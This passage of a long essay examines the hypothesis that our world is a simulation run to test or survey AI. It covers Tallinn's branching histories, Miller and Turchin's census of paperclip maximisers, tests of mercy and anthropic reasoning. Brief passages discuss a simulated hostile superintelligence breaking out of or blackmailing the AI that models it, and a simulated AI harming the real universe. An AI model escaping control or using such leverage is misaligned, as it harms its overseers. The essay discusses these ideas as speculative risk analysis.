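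However, sharing the past doesn't add any late moments. If the superintelligence ran 1,024 separate histories, it would simulate 10,240 moments, including the same 1,024 at the last step. The tree avoids about 80% of that computation, all of it in the earlier steps. More people live close to superintelligence only if the simulator uses the freed computation to run more histories. With the computation needed for the separate histories, it could run five such trees and reach 5,120 endings.

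Running the tree to the last branch is also worthwhile only if late changes affect what AI a species builds. If the species' character largely determines that, the simulator would learn little from rerunning the final year and would do better to branch much earlier.

Tallinn's motive has a weakness of its own. His simulator wants to talk to other superintelligences, so simulating human history only uses up resources before the conversation can start. The simulated partner must also have an original somewhere, which Tallinn makes plausible by assuming a vast and varied multiverse. That original takes part only if it has picked out the simulator in the same way, from all the other superintelligences it could simulate. Otherwise the simulator learns about a superintelligence that never hears from it. Turchin and colleagues mention a similar purpose, acausal trade, in which agents that cannot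 communicate cooperate by predicting each other. A simulator might run worlds like ours to learn which trading partners to expect.

### Miller and Turchin's census

In *Our Reality*, posted in April 2025, Miller and Turchin propose a purpose closer to military intelligence. Their simulator is a "paperclip maximiser", the stock name for a powerful AI with an arbitrary goal that ignores human welfare, though they say its goal is almost certainly not paperclips. It expects to meet rivals as it spreads through the cosmos, and must decide how much of its resources to devote to military capacity. If superintelligences can work out one another's values, they might also trade or avoid wars before they meet.

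There are too many possible superintelligences to go through one by one. Evolution produces a much narrower range of minds, so the simulator starts with evolved species and records which superintelligence each one builds. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin's July 2025 letter to the simulator, describes this as cataloguing births.

Their argument has four core premises:

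1. We are likely to create a paperclip maximiser.
2. Humans are not very unusual for a technological species, so other species often create paperclip maximisers too.
3. Whatever its goal, a paperclip maximiser will devote significant resources to working out which other superintelligences it will meet.
4. We are most likely to be in whichever category of simulation contains the most conscious observers like us.

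Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had already posted a similar idea, objected in the discussion that the simulator does not have to be a paperclip maximiser, because an aligned superintelligence that expands through space will have the same neighbours and want the same information. He added that we could infer little about our own chances of aligning AI from living in such a simulation, because the simulator runs it to find out what those chances are.

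If Miles is right, the argument works without its first premise, assuming only that superintelligences of some kind are common and expand. That makes the argument easier to believe, but we can no longer infer that whoever is running the simulation is indifferent to us.

The simulator need not have any connection with humans, which weakens two of Bostrom's options. Turchin and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that neither our extinction nor our descendants' moral scruples would stop aliens from simulating us. They acknowledge, however, that if our extinction is inevitable, other civilisations are probably just as fragile, and fewer of them would survive to run simulations.

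### The empty sky

In 1950, at the Los Alamos laboratory, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues about aliens, "Where are they?" The puzzle of why such a large universe looks lifeless is now known as the Fermi paradox.

Our sky could be empty of aliens because simulators left them out. *The Temporal Singularity* (2018), a paper on fast-running simulated civilisations, cites an early version of this idea, Baxter's "Planetarium Hypothesis" of 2001. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) compares the omission to how astronomers simulate the inside of the Sun without including other stars.

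The simulators may also see no sign of other civilisations and want to know why. Turchin and colleagues call a simulation made to answer this question a "Fermi simulation". Aliens could simulate many possible civilisations to estimate how common civilisations are, what AIs they build and how often they destroy themselves. For example, they might start one set of runs with two nuclear-armed powers and record how often the two fight a war from which the civilisation never recovers. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a run would cover about 150 years, from the start of the 20th century to the arrival of superintelligence, because most of the critical choices fall in that period.

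Miller and Turchin treat the apparent absence of aliens as evidence for their thesis. They reason that we are worth simulating only if no aliens constrain us, and that this also explains why nobody has told us not to build a paperclip maximiser. But anyone who simulates a single planet to save computing power, including a historian or a game designer, will leave out aliens. In base reality, too, a civilisation is free to build a dangerous AI only if no aliens are restraining it.

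The empty sky may not be much evidence that we are in a simulation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that, given how uncertain the relevant science is, it was not unlikely that we would be alone in the galaxy or even in the observable universe. Suppose an unsimulated civilisation has a 30% chance of seeing an empty sky and a simulated civilisation always sees one. Someone who initially gave the simulation hypothesis a 1% probability should then raise it to about 3% after seeing an empty sky.

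*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, from November 2025, raises another possibility that requires no simulation. Aliens may already be watching us while staying mostly hidden. If so, they are unlikely to let us build an AI that could consume the galaxy.

If life like ours is extremely rare, the motive Miller and Turchin propose is also weaker, because their simulator may have no rivals to meet. It might need simulations to discover that it is alone, but these could cover chemistry and early evolution and would not need to include people deciding which AI to build.

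### Suffering, our early date and other evidence

Miller and Turchin also cite suffering as evidence, since a paperclip maximiser wouldn't care about it. But neither would any other indifferent simulator, and suffering fits base reality too, where evolution produces pain without anyone intending it. If aligned superintelligences also simulate worlds to learn about their rivals, as Miles suggests, the suffering in our world is evidence that it isn't one of their simulations.

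We live early in the history of the universe, which is better evidence for this motive specifically. A superintelligence that arises early has time to expand into more space, so the simulator is more likely to meet it and has reason to simulate more early civilisations. A simulator interested in history or entertainment would not have this reason. However, early superintelligences that take over everything they reach would prevent many later civilisations from existing, so civilisations in base reality would also tend to be early.

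Miller and Turchin offer an explanation for humanity's reckless race to build AI. They think aligned superintelligences vary less than unaligned ones, so the simulator needs fewer runs of wise species than of reckless ones to see the full range. This explanation, too, applies only to a census of AIs. The sampling logic is sound, but recklessness may simply be normal. And because aligned AIs take their values from their makers, they could vary as much as species do.

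A reader extended the sampling idea by suggesting that the simulator might concentrate on situations that could go either way. Statisticians call this kind of method importance sampling. The reader gave the example of testing a poker program without playing 100 million random hands. The tester plays 100 hands from each of 100,000 starting deals, picks the 10,000 deals with the least predictable results and plays 1,000 more hands from each. If the tester gives these extra hands less weight in the final count, the estimate remains accurate.

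A simulator that worked this way would create many worlds in which important events depended on something like a coin toss. The reader's example is the bullet that narrowly missed Donald Trump. The prediction of many close calls is hard to check because people remember them and forget the events whose outcome was never in doubt.

Other items on Miller and Turchin's list are mainly evidence against the idea that our world is simulated for entertainment. History has no satisfying plot, and most of us have dull roles in it, although they concede that Sam Altman and Elon Musk should find this less convincing. They also cite the complexity of the world and the simplicity of its physical laws, and admit that the second point weakens the first. If either complexity or simplicity would have counted in favour of the thesis, neither is much evidence for it.

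### Ways the argument could fail

Miller and Turchin list eight ways they could be wrong, some of which would undermine almost any version of the AI-testing argument. We may not be in a simulation, or most simulations of people like us may have other purposes. The universe may be infinite, with infinitely many observers like us inside and outside simulations, so that the fraction who are simulated has no meaning. Miller and Turchin also acknowledge that we may not create a paperclip maximiser.

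The remaining four challenge the simulator's reasons for creating people like us:

- Game theory may make all superintelligences predictable to one another, so that simulating their origins is pointless.
- It may be cheaper to estimate the range of superintelligences directly.
- Efficient simulations may contain no conscious observers.
- Intelligent life may be so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that the simulator expects never to meet a rival.

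Game theory seems more useful for war than for trade. A superintelligence might use it to predict that any sensible rival will compare the two sides' forces and prefer a deal to a damaging fight. But game theory takes each side's goals as given, and a superintelligence has to know what its rival wants before it can offer a trade.

One reader objected that someone preparing for war with an unknown superintelligence would do better to build weapons and study advanced game theory. He thought a mature superintelligence would have changed so much that studying its human makers to understand it would be like studying single-celled organisms to understand human psychology. The comparison is weaker if superintelligences keep their original goals, because those goals come from their makers.

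The objection that simpler models might be enough is harder to answer, and it also weakens the case for simulating a full civilisation to test an AI before release. Another reader argued that the same resources could run a far larger number of simplified worlds, perhaps without any conscious beings. A defender of the argument replied that the surroundings can be crude, but the brains must be detailed enough to make realistic decisions. Even then, the simulator might give detailed brains only to the people whose decisions affect AI, which would leave few conscious observers.

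Studying rivals could also be dangerous. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a page of advice for AI designers, recommends building the first AIs so that they don't think about aliens at all. A hostile superintelligence that an AI simulates might break out or blackmail the AI, and the AI might mistreat conscious beings while modelling their civilisation. In the comments on that page, Paul Christiano said he was not concerned about the prospect of simulating a hostile superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, replied that he was worried about a particular case, in which an AI with great computing power was designed to hold back but contained a smaller hostile mind under no such restriction. A mature superintelligence acting freely would not have that weakness, although it might still prefer to stop a run before the simulated AI became powerful.

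### Studying philosophy or rewarding mercy

Another reader of Miller and Turchin's post suggested that the simulators may be trying to solve philosophy. They would watch how other civilisations approach it, partly to find blind spots in their own thinking and partly to see whether advanced civilisations agree on values or on what counts as rational.

An obvious objection is that the simulated people would do better philosophy if the simulators shared what they knew. The reader replied that the simulators might fear their own approach is wrong but so attractive that anyone who learned it would stop looking for another. That is a good reason to withhold what they know, but it doesn't explain why they would concentrate on the years just before superintelligence, unless they expect AI to take over the philosophy.

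*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, also from April 2025, describes a test of mercy. The simulators create a world in which someone appears to hold absolute power, and watch how that person treats the weak. In the main example, a group of old women have mastered magic and rule everyone else. If they are merciful, the simulators take them out of the simulation and give them control of far more resources. If they are cruel, the simulators withhold the reward but don't punish them harshly, because the simulators may be in a test themselves. When the rulers decide to torture someone, the simulators replace that person with an actor. They also edit what the rulers believe about mathematics and logic, so that the rulers can't prove by reasoning that their world is real.

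The simulators run these tests because they fear someone stronger. People who expect to lose to an unaligned superintelligence, for instance, would want it to suspect that it too is in a test of mercy. A critic replied that a powerful civilisation that had already solved the alignment problem would have no reason to run such tests. The proposer answered that any conflict in which one side fears total defeat would provide a reason. Another critic asked how the AI could know what its simulators value, since they might be crystal people who care only about rocks.

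In our world, the powerful party could be humanity, judged on its treatment of animals, or the superintelligence we build, judged on its treatment of us. But if actors replace the victims, a person in real pain has evidence against this version. In the discussion of *Our Reality*, one of its two authors, who has chronic pain, argued similarly that at least some of the world's suffering must be real.

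### Comparison with testing before release

| Purpose | What the simulators measure | Number of runs | When a run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing their own AI | How one particular AI behaves | Dozens to millions, depending on the risk they accept | When the AI has had enough chances to misbehave |
| Studying AI risk before release | How often civilisations fail, and which policies help | Hundreds to tens of thousands | When the outcome is clear |
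| Tallinn's search | Which superintelligences are worth talking to | As many as it takes to find good partners | After the conversation |
| Miller and Turchin's census | Which kinds of superintelligence evolved species build | Thousands for common kinds, millions for rare ones | Around the creation of superintelligence |
| Testing mercy | How the powerful treat the weak | Enough to make real rulers doubt their position | When the powerful have shown how they behave |

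To have a 95% chance of seeing a certain kind of superintelligence at least once, a simulator conducting a census needs about 3,000 runs if one civilisation in a thousand builds that kind, and about three million if one in a million does. If one civilisation in a hundred leads to a superintelligence that conducts such a census, 97% of people at our stage would be simulated with 3,000 runs per census, and more than 99.99% with three million. If only one in ten thousand does, the shares are 23% and 99.7%.

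A superintelligence can run more simulations than a civilisation that hasn't built one yet, and it has no release deadline. But it might not care about very rare kinds of rival. If it expects to meet ten rivals, the chance that any of them belongs to a one-in-a-million kind is about one in 100,000. It would probably stop long before three million runs unless they used almost no resources.

Choosing when to end a run is a problem for the census. Turchin and colleagues note that a simulator who stops before self-improving AI appears will miss most of the interesting data. If the run continues, the new superintelligence may start its own simulations, and the computing power needed will grow enormously. Miller and Turchin favour stopping early. They add that a simulated superintelligence could harm the real universe, and that similar superintelligences outside the simulation might regard simulating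 one as a hostile act. Their simulator would infer how the AI would behave from the people who were about to build it, so it would have to be very good at predicting an AI's behaviour without running it. A simulator with that ability would have little need to test its own AI, but it would still need simulations to find out what strangers build.

Miller and Turchin predict that our simulation will end or reset once we lose control to a superintelligence or make sure we never build one. We could only ever observe this prediction failing, because nobody inside the simulation would be left if it came true. Simulators deciding whether to release their own AI would have reason to keep watching for longer, to learn how a superintelligence treats the people who made it. If we are still here many years after building one, that will count more heavily against Miller and Turchin's census than against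 the hypothesis that we are in a test before release.

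## Whether living just before superintelligence is evidence of being simulated

If superintelligence is close, people alive today live at a very unusual time. Nearly everyone before us died without seeing a computer, and anyone after us may live in a world that a superintelligence has reshaped. In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin count this as evidence for their thesis. They find it strange that we live so close to what may be the most important event ever, and reason that it would not be strange if most conscious beings lived in simulations of the years just before it. Tallinn's talk *Why Now?* takes its title from the same puzzle.

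The inference is an example of anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular kind of observer at a particular place and time. Philosophers disagree about the rules for such reasoning, and under some of them, living just before superintelligence is not evidence either way about whether we are simulated.

### The step as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence. Written with odds, it is:

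odds of S after E = odds of S before E × P(E | S) / P(E | R)

S is the hypothesis that we live in a simulation containing only people of our own time, R is the hypothesis that we live in base reality, and E is the observation that we are alive now. P(E | S) is the probability of E if S is true. If E is ten times as likely under S as under R, observing E raises the odds of S against R tenfold.

If our world is a simulation of the present period alone, everyone in it lives just before superintelligence, so the probability of living now is 1. If our world is real, the probability depends on whom we count. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have been born so far, and about 8 billion of them, or 7%, are alive now. If one could have been any of those people, living now is about 14 times as likely in the simulation as in the real world.

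The effect of a factor of 14 depends on the probability one starts with. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of about 0.1% to 1%, while Chalmers gives it at least 25%.

| Probability of S before | Probability of S after a factor of 14 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 25% | 82% |

The table overstates the argument's effect, because the philosophers' figures cover simulations of every kind and the factor applies only to S. A simulation of the whole of human history, like Bostrom's ancestor simulations, also has only 7% of its people alive now, so living now is not evidence for it. Someone who starts with a 1% probability of being simulated, divided equally between the two kinds, ends up at about 7%. The factor for a simulation that begins around 1900 is in between, and is 7 if half its inhabitants are alive now. Chalmers also chose his figure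 knowing what century he lives in, so multiplying it by 14 may count the same evidence twice.

The factor becomes enormous if we include people not yet born. *Forecast for the Next Eon* compares a humanity of 100 billion people with one of 10^18. People alive now are one in 125 million of the larger total, so E favours S by a factor of 125 million, which would outweigh almost anyone's initial doubts about S.

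But this compares S only with a base reality in which humanity has a vast future. If humanity instead dies out soon, the people alive now remain about 7% of everyone who ever lives. Suppose someone starts by giving S a probability of 1% and thinks that, if we are in base reality, a vast future and an early end are equally likely. The chance of living now in base reality is then about 3.5%. Living now is therefore about 29 times as likely under S, which raises the probability of S to only 22%. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to the early end. For S to reach 94%, this person would have to start out 99% sure that humanity has a vast future if we are in base reality.

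The reasoning that favours an early end for humanity is called the Doomsday argument. If an urn holds either ten numbered balls or a million, and you draw number seven, it probably holds ten. Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* identifies the crucial step as setting the probability of having your particular place in the order of births equal to one divided by the number of people who will ever exist. Anyone who accepts that step has to treat our early date as evidence for extinction as well as for simulation. Miller and Turchin expect us to build an AI that ignores human welfare, so they in particular have little reason to count on 10^18 descendants.

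### Self-sampling and self-indication

All these calculations use the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which treats each of us as a random draw from all the observers who actually exist, whether past, present or future. Its main rival, the self-indication assumption (SIA), treats each of us as a random draw from all possible observers. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why we see no aliens, defines both this way.

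Imagine a building with two rooms and a host who tosses a fair coin. On heads, the host puts one person in Room 1 and leaves Room 2 empty. On tails, the host puts one person in each room. You wake up in one of the rooms without knowing which.

If you use SSA, the number of people is no evidence about the coin, so you give heads a probability of 1/2. Then you learn that you are in Room 1. You were certain to be there if the coin landed heads and had a 1/2 chance of being there if it landed tails, so the probability of heads rises to 2/3.

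If you use SIA, you start with three possible people, one if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, so you give heads a probability of 1/3. When you learn that you are in Room 1, the probability of heads rises to 1/2, the usual value for a fair coin.

In the simulation case, Room 1 is the present and Room 2 is the rest of history, so heads is a simulation of the present alone. With SSA, finding yourself in Room 1 is evidence for the simulation, and this evidence is stronger the more people Room 2 holds, which is where the factor of 14 comes from. With SIA, the full history starts with a fourteenfold advantage because it contains about 14 times as many people. Learning the date removes exactly that advantage, so our special date has no net effect on the odds.

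SIA instead weights each possibility by how many people share our situation. Suppose we think it equally likely that simulations are impossible and that there are a thousand simulated worlds like ours for every real one. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (Kipping, 2020) averages over this kind of uncertainty. In a simplified version of its method, our probability of being simulated is half of 1,000/1,001, or just under 50%, and it never passes 50% however many simulations there are. Someone using SIA would first give the second possibility 1,001 times as much weight, because it contains 1,001 times as many people in our position, and would arrive at 99.8%.

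SSA and SIA can agree. Suppose the far future contains 10^18 people whatever happens, and we are unsure only whether it also runs a thousand simulations of our time. The simulations would make people in our position about a thousand times more common among all observers, so SSA favours their existence by about a thousand to one, as SIA does. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* similarly suggests that both rules may support the view that we live in a simulation of history run in the far future.

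Even then, observers at our stage would still be rare, because the simulations raise their share from one in 125 million to only one in 125,000. One reader made this objection to Tallinn's theory, arguing that superintelligences presumably care more about each other than about the people who came before them. If they use little of their computing power to simulate us, the theory doesn't explain why we find ourselves living now.

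How much superintelligences would devote to such simulations is guesswork. In the discussion of *Are we so good to simulate*, a commenter guessed, with very little confidence, that simulations run for science or trade make up more than one part in 100,000 of everything, weighted by how much each thing counts. The commenter thought perhaps half of those would match our position shortly before superintelligence. If we read this as a share of all people and again assume 10^18 of them, simulated people in our position outnumber real ones by about 600 to one. This ratio comes almost entirely from the guess about what superintelligences want to simulate, so a Neolithic farmer who knew they were especially interested in simulating early agriculture could have reasoned the same way.

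Neither rule has won general acceptance. *Is Many Likelier than Few* examines several arguments for SIA and finds them flawed or inconclusive, and Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, was still building a mathematical framework for comparing the competing solutions precisely. The best-known difficulty for SIA is Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, accepts this result and still prefers SIA to SSA. Robert Miles doesn't take his own version of the AI-testing idea very seriously, partly because he finds anthropic reasoning too confusing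 to trust.

### Self-indication and the Great Filter

SIA has led some writers to expect disaster, but simulations change that conclusion. The Great Filter is whatever prevents almost every star from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. Let d be the probability that a star produces a civilisation at our stage, and e the probability that such a civilisation then spreads. Since we see no other civilisations, d × e must be tiny. Under SIA, a large d is more likely because it means more people in our position. But if d is large, e must be tiny, so civilisations like ours almost never spread through space.

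The effect is strong. Suppose d × e is 10^-10 and, before applying SIA, d is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 10^-10 and 1. SIA weights the probability of each value by d, which leaves a 90% probability that d is above one in ten and e is therefore below one in a billion.

In *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu and Shulman (2021) reply that this calculation leaves out simulated people. They suppose that, per galaxy, an intergalactic civilisation could simulate a trillion times as many people in our apparent position as a universe full of doomed planets would contain. SIA then favours the intergalactic civilisation by a trillion to one and places us in one of its simulations. Xu and Shulman argue only that people who use SIA to predict doom should accept this conclusion, and do not endorse SIA themselves.

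Readers pointed out that the conclusion is still bad for us. If we assume we are in base reality, we exclude the simulated people from the calculation, and SIA again implies that we will never spread across the stars. If we are simulated, our world will probably end early, because simulating a civilisation's early stages takes far fewer resources than simulating its expansion.

Xu and Shulman's argument also gives no special support to the hypothesis that our world is an AI test, because SIA favours whichever hypothesis puts the most people in our position, whatever the simulators' purpose.

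### Nobody else has your bookshelf

If we count only simulated people who share our exact situation, there may be none. A simulation of the 21st century would probably get small details wrong, such as which books are on your shelf. You could then identify yourself as the person who owns the exact books on your shelf, and that person lives in base reality.

Carlsmith thinks this defeats the usual form of the simulation argument, in which we accept a picture of the world and then find that we cannot tell where we are in it. He thinks a better form survives. It starts before we look at any evidence, with two similar worlds that differ in whether our books stand on a real shelf or a simulated one. Nothing about the books makes the world with the real shelf much more likely. If there are nine simulated histories for every real one, our shelf could be in any of the ten, so we should give the real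 one a probability of no more than 10%.

The same reply applies when the simulators belong to another species, as they might in an AI test. If humanity resolved to simulate only squid people, every simulated person we knew of would be a squid person, but that would not rule out our being simulated. Before looking at any evidence, a world where humans simulate squid people seems about as likely as one where another species simulates humans who plan to simulate squid people. Carlsmith is less sure of this case because the two worlds resemble each other only in outline.

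Carlsmith also worries that the same reasoning would apply even if science had shown simulations to be impossible. There might still be a civilisation running a vast number of simulations in which science appears to show exactly that. Unless we consider such a civilisation unlikely by an equally vast factor, the reasoning implies that we live in one of its simulations. An argument that no evidence could defeat deserves suspicion, and Carlsmith treats this as a reason for caution about simulation arguments in general.

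### Tallinn's tree and the missing years

Most moments in Tallinn's tree of simulated histories come near the end. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, applied the self-indication assumption (SIA) to this tree in 2012. If we knew only that we were somewhere in the tree, we would probably be at its last stage. But we already know which stage of history we have reached, and we want to know whether it is the last.

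Armstrong compared several possible worlds. In a simple version, the number of simulated worlds doubles at each stage, and our stage has eight:

- A four-stage tree ends at our stage. It contains 15 simulated stages in total.
- A five-stage tree continues for one stage beyond ours, and the total is 31.
- Eight separate histories each run through all four stages, for a total of 32.

SIA does not favour any of these over the others, because all three have eight worlds at our stage. To prefer the four-stage tree, we would have to assume that larger totals are less likely. That assumption helps Tallinn's theory, but it helps other theories more. A superintelligence could simulate only the final years and fill in the earlier history with statistics, which would produce as many people in our position with less computation. It could even simulate only you, over and over. According to Armstrong,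 SIA would favour this last theory unless its initial probability were extremely low.

In 2012, a reader objected that if the number of simulated people grows exponentially until superintelligence arrives, we should be a fraction of a second away from it, not years or decades. The force of this objection depends on how fast the tree branches. If the number of worlds doubles every second, almost everyone in the tree lives in its last few seconds. If it doubles every year, only about one moment in a thousand lies ten years or more from the end. Superintelligence had still not appeared 14 years after the objection, so even with yearly doubling, only about one moment in 16,000 would be as far from the end as the objector's was.

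A defender could answer that the simulator would branch only where a change might lead to a different AI, perhaps when someone founds a laboratory or signs a treaty, rather than every second. If the number of worlds doubled once a decade, living 14 years from the end would not be odd. But then only half the moments would fall in the last decade, so branching would explain much less about why we live so close to superintelligence.

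The objection doesn't apply under SIA, because people at other stages don't count. But our date is also unremarkable under SIA. Anyone who uses SSA to argue that the date is evidence has to explain why we are not much closer to the end.

### Who belongs in the reference class

If our date is evidence that we are simulated, a Neolithic farmer's date should have been evidence that he was not. A simulation of only our time contains no Neolithic farmers, so his date rules out his being in one. One reader found it puzzling that the farmer could never have drawn this conclusion, but the probability does not depend on what he could work out.

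Whether we should count the farmer at all is a harder question. Under SSA, one reasons as if one had been picked at random from a set of observers, called the reference class, but SSA does not specify which set to use. Turchin would restrict it to people who are able to consider whether they live in a computer simulation. That excludes the farmer, but it also removes most of the factor of 14, because most people who have ever been able to consider this are alive today. If 80% of them are, the factor is only 1.25. It could still be large if we count future people, unless they will know the answer and so have no reason to ask.

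*The Noonday Argument* (2021) goes further, arguing that a physical theory cannot treat observers as identical if they know different things about their own position. We know that we live in the age of computers. The farmer did not, so we could not have turned out to be him. If we count only people who share our beliefs about the date, the date stops being evidence, and what matters is how many of those people are simulated, as in Bostrom's original argument.

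Including non-human animals in the reference class also creates a problem, because they vastly outnumber humans and being human would itself be surprising. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, weights each mind by its size, which makes human experience typical again. But superintelligent minds would then have far more weight than ours, so if they were going to dominate the future, we should expect to be one of them. Pereira starts from the same kind of surprise as Miller and Turchin, but he concludes that superintelligence, whose arrival would make our date special, is less likely to come into existence at all.

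The factor of 14 also depends on whether we count people or moments of experience. *Forecast for the Next Eon* suggests counting moments, since an immortal would otherwise count no more than someone who died young. Suppose people alive today live 70 years on average and everyone before them averaged 30. The living would then account for about 15% of all the years humans have lived, and the factor would drop to about 7.

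### Whether we are really so special

People overrate their own importance, and many generations have believed that history was about to reach its climax. If one person in five believes this in ordinary times, believing it can favour S by at most a factor of five. A defender can reply that some evidence does not depend on vanity, since anyone can check that computers are new and improving quickly. But these facts do not show that superintelligence is near, which the argument requires.

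*Our Reality* adds the more personal coincidence that its authors and probably its readers are unusually interested in superintelligence. This is weak evidence of being simulated, because people without that interest would not be reading the paper. The curiosity that draws people to work on AI also draws them to arguments about simulations, and it would do so in base reality too.

Carlsmith also doubts that fame adds much to a person's probability of being simulated. He compares Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines. Suppose a future civilisation runs a hundred simulations of our whole era and a million more in which Trump is the only conscious person. In that future, the janitor has a 99% chance of being simulated and Trump has a 99.9999% chance. If each thinks there is a 40% chance that such simulations happen, the janitor's overall probability of being simulated is 39.6% and Trump's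 is 40%.

Our world also has features that count against its being a simulation. One critic points out that many simulated worlds would be recognizable as simulations, for instance because they had no history or had a visible creator, while ours has a consistent past going back to the Big Bang. If only one simulated person in twenty lives in a world as convincing as ours, that cancels a factor of 14. This is a good point about simulations in general, but it matters less for AI tests, because the simulators have a reason to hide that they are running a test. A convincing world therefore makes a test more likely relative to a game or a work of art.

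### Infinite universes

Miller and Turchin concede that in an infinite universe the fraction of people who are simulated may have no meaning. The fraction depends on the order in which people are counted. Listing real and simulated people alternately gives a fraction of one half, while listing ten simulated people after each real one gives ten elevenths, even though both lists eventually include everyone.

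Turchin and colleagues suggest counting only the people in the observable universe. That gives a definite answer if we are in base reality, but if we are simulated, the universe we observe may be nothing like the one that contains the computer. Bostrom has suggested counting within a sphere and finding the value the fraction approaches as the sphere grows. Cosmologists face the same problem when they ask what a typical observer in an infinite universe would see, and they have no agreed solution.

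Turchin and colleagues also consider whether every mind should count equally. A computer running a mind could in principle be sliced into two thinner computers, each running the same mind on half the energy, and it seems odd that this would double anyone's probability of being simulated. They therefore suggest weighting minds by the energy used to run them. In their example, each simulated mind uses a millionth of the energy of a human brain, but there are a billion simulations, so simulated minds still outweigh real ones by a thousand to one. If a modest testing programme ran only a thousand simulations, the same weighting would reduce the probability of being simulated to about 0.1%.

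### Nesov's objection

In the discussion of *Our Reality*, Vladimir Nesov rejected the question. He thinks we should assign probabilities to possible worlds, not to our location within a world. If a world contains a thousand copies of your mind, all of them make the same choice and jointly shape that one world. In his view, counting the world a thousand times because you appear in it a thousand times is a mistake. He also thinks the probability of being one copy rather than another has no clear meaning, because no decision depends on it.

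Armstrong's anthropic decision theory takes a similar approach. Suppose the host offers everyone in the two-room building a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and you know that anyone else there will decide as you do. If you care about everyone's total winnings, you should pay up to 67p, as someone using SIA would, because two people hold tickets if the coin landed tails, so that outcome counts twice as much. If you care about the average winnings per person, you should pay only up to 50p, as someone using SSA would. Both buyers agree about the coin and differ only in what they value, so on this approach the dispute between SSA and SIA need not be about facts.

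If Nesov is right, living just before superintelligence cannot make it probable that we are simulated. We can only learn from it which possible worlds contain people like us, and those include both simulated and unsimulated worlds.

One reply was that the simulators in Miller and Turchin's story invent civilisations that never existed. The people in such a world have no copies in base reality, so they cannot treat base reality as the place where their choices count. This weakens Nesov's objection, because he allows us to assign probabilities to different possible worlds, and a world in which someone invented us is a different possible world from one in which we evolved. But he rules out multiplying the probability of the invented world by the number of people it contains. We would have to judge how likely a superintelligence is to run such simulations at all, and knowing that we live just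 before superintelligence does little to help us judge that.

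## What it would take to simulate a civilisation that builds AI

Every version of the AI-testing argument assumes that someone can simulate a world like ours up to the point where its people build a superintelligence. How hard that is depends on how much of the world the simulators compute. Simulating every particle on Earth looks impossible for any computer that obeys known physics, but simulating only the people takes far less computing power. The simulators would need even less if they could learn what they want without simulating people in detail, but those simulations may not contain anyone conscious.

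### The cost of simulating brains

Bostrom gives two estimates of the computing power needed to run a human mind. One starts with the part of the retina that sharpens contrast, which researchers understand well, and scales up the computation needed to reproduce it to the whole brain. This gives about 10^14 operations per second. The other multiplies the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by how often they fire, and gives 10^16 to 10^17. The true figure could be higher if the inner workings of each synapse matter. Sensory input adds very little, because all our senses together carry at most about 10^8 bits per second.

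Bostrom estimates the total for all of human history by multiplying these rates by 100 billion people living 50 years each. The 2001 version of his paper gives a total of 10^32 to 10^35 operations, but the factors in its footnote multiply to between 10^33 and 10^36. The footnote also uses a year that is ten times too short, and correcting it gives 10^34 to 10^37. These errors make little difference to his argument, because a planet-mass computer performing 10^42 operations per second would still complete the corrected total in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

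A civilisation test needs only the last part of human history. If an average of 5.5 billion people are alive over a century, and simulating each takes 10^16 operations per second, the century (about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds) requires about 2 × 10^35 operations. This is still about a ninth of the operations needed for all human history at the same rate, because so much of the human life ever lived is recent. If the simulators run only a thousand decision-makers in detail, the century requires about 3 × 10^28 operations, or 5.5 million times fewer.

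These totals are small enough that a civilisation might not need a planet-sized computer. Bostrom cites Eric Drexler's design for a machine the size of a sugar cube, not counting cooling and power supply, that would perform 10^21 instructions per second. If one instruction is equivalent to one operation, a single cube would run the thousand-person century in about a year. Running all 5.5 billion people in the same time would take 5.5 million cubes, which would fit in a small room. Nobody has built such a machine, and the simulators would also need to know how a brain works, or at least how to copy one. But if a civilisation had both the computers and this knowledge before it had superintelligence, it could test its AI before release, as the original form of the argument requires.

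### The computers inside the simulation

A computer is harder to simulate convincingly than a rock. People build computers to exploit microscopic processes and can check the results, so Bostrom thinks a simulation may have to track every logic element in them. He expects that simulating our machines might eventually take more computing power than simulating our brains.

In a simulation of people building AI, the simulated computers could need more computation than the simulated brains early on. Simulating the brains of a thousand decision-makers at 10^16 operations per second each takes 10^19 operations per second. A modern AI chip performs roughly 10^15, so ten thousand chips match the thousand brains. If the simulated world runs ten million chips for the last decade of the century, they perform about 3 × 10^30 operations, a hundred times the total for the decision-makers' brains over the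 whole century.

The simulators could save some of this computation by running the inhabitants' programs directly on their own hardware instead of reproducing every transistor, and by skipping calculations whose results nobody sees. But they can't skip training the AI if that AI is what they want to study. The thousand-person simulation therefore saves less computation than it first appears to, though even with the chips included it needs about 50,000 times less than the version with everyone in it.

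### Simulating every particle

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, uses two limits to calculate the energy and storage needed to simulate physics itself. A computer that erases one bit of information must give off at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is its temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Under the holographic principle, an idea from the study of black holes, the surface area of a region of space limits how much information the region can contain. Vazza treats this maximum as the amount the simulators would have to store.

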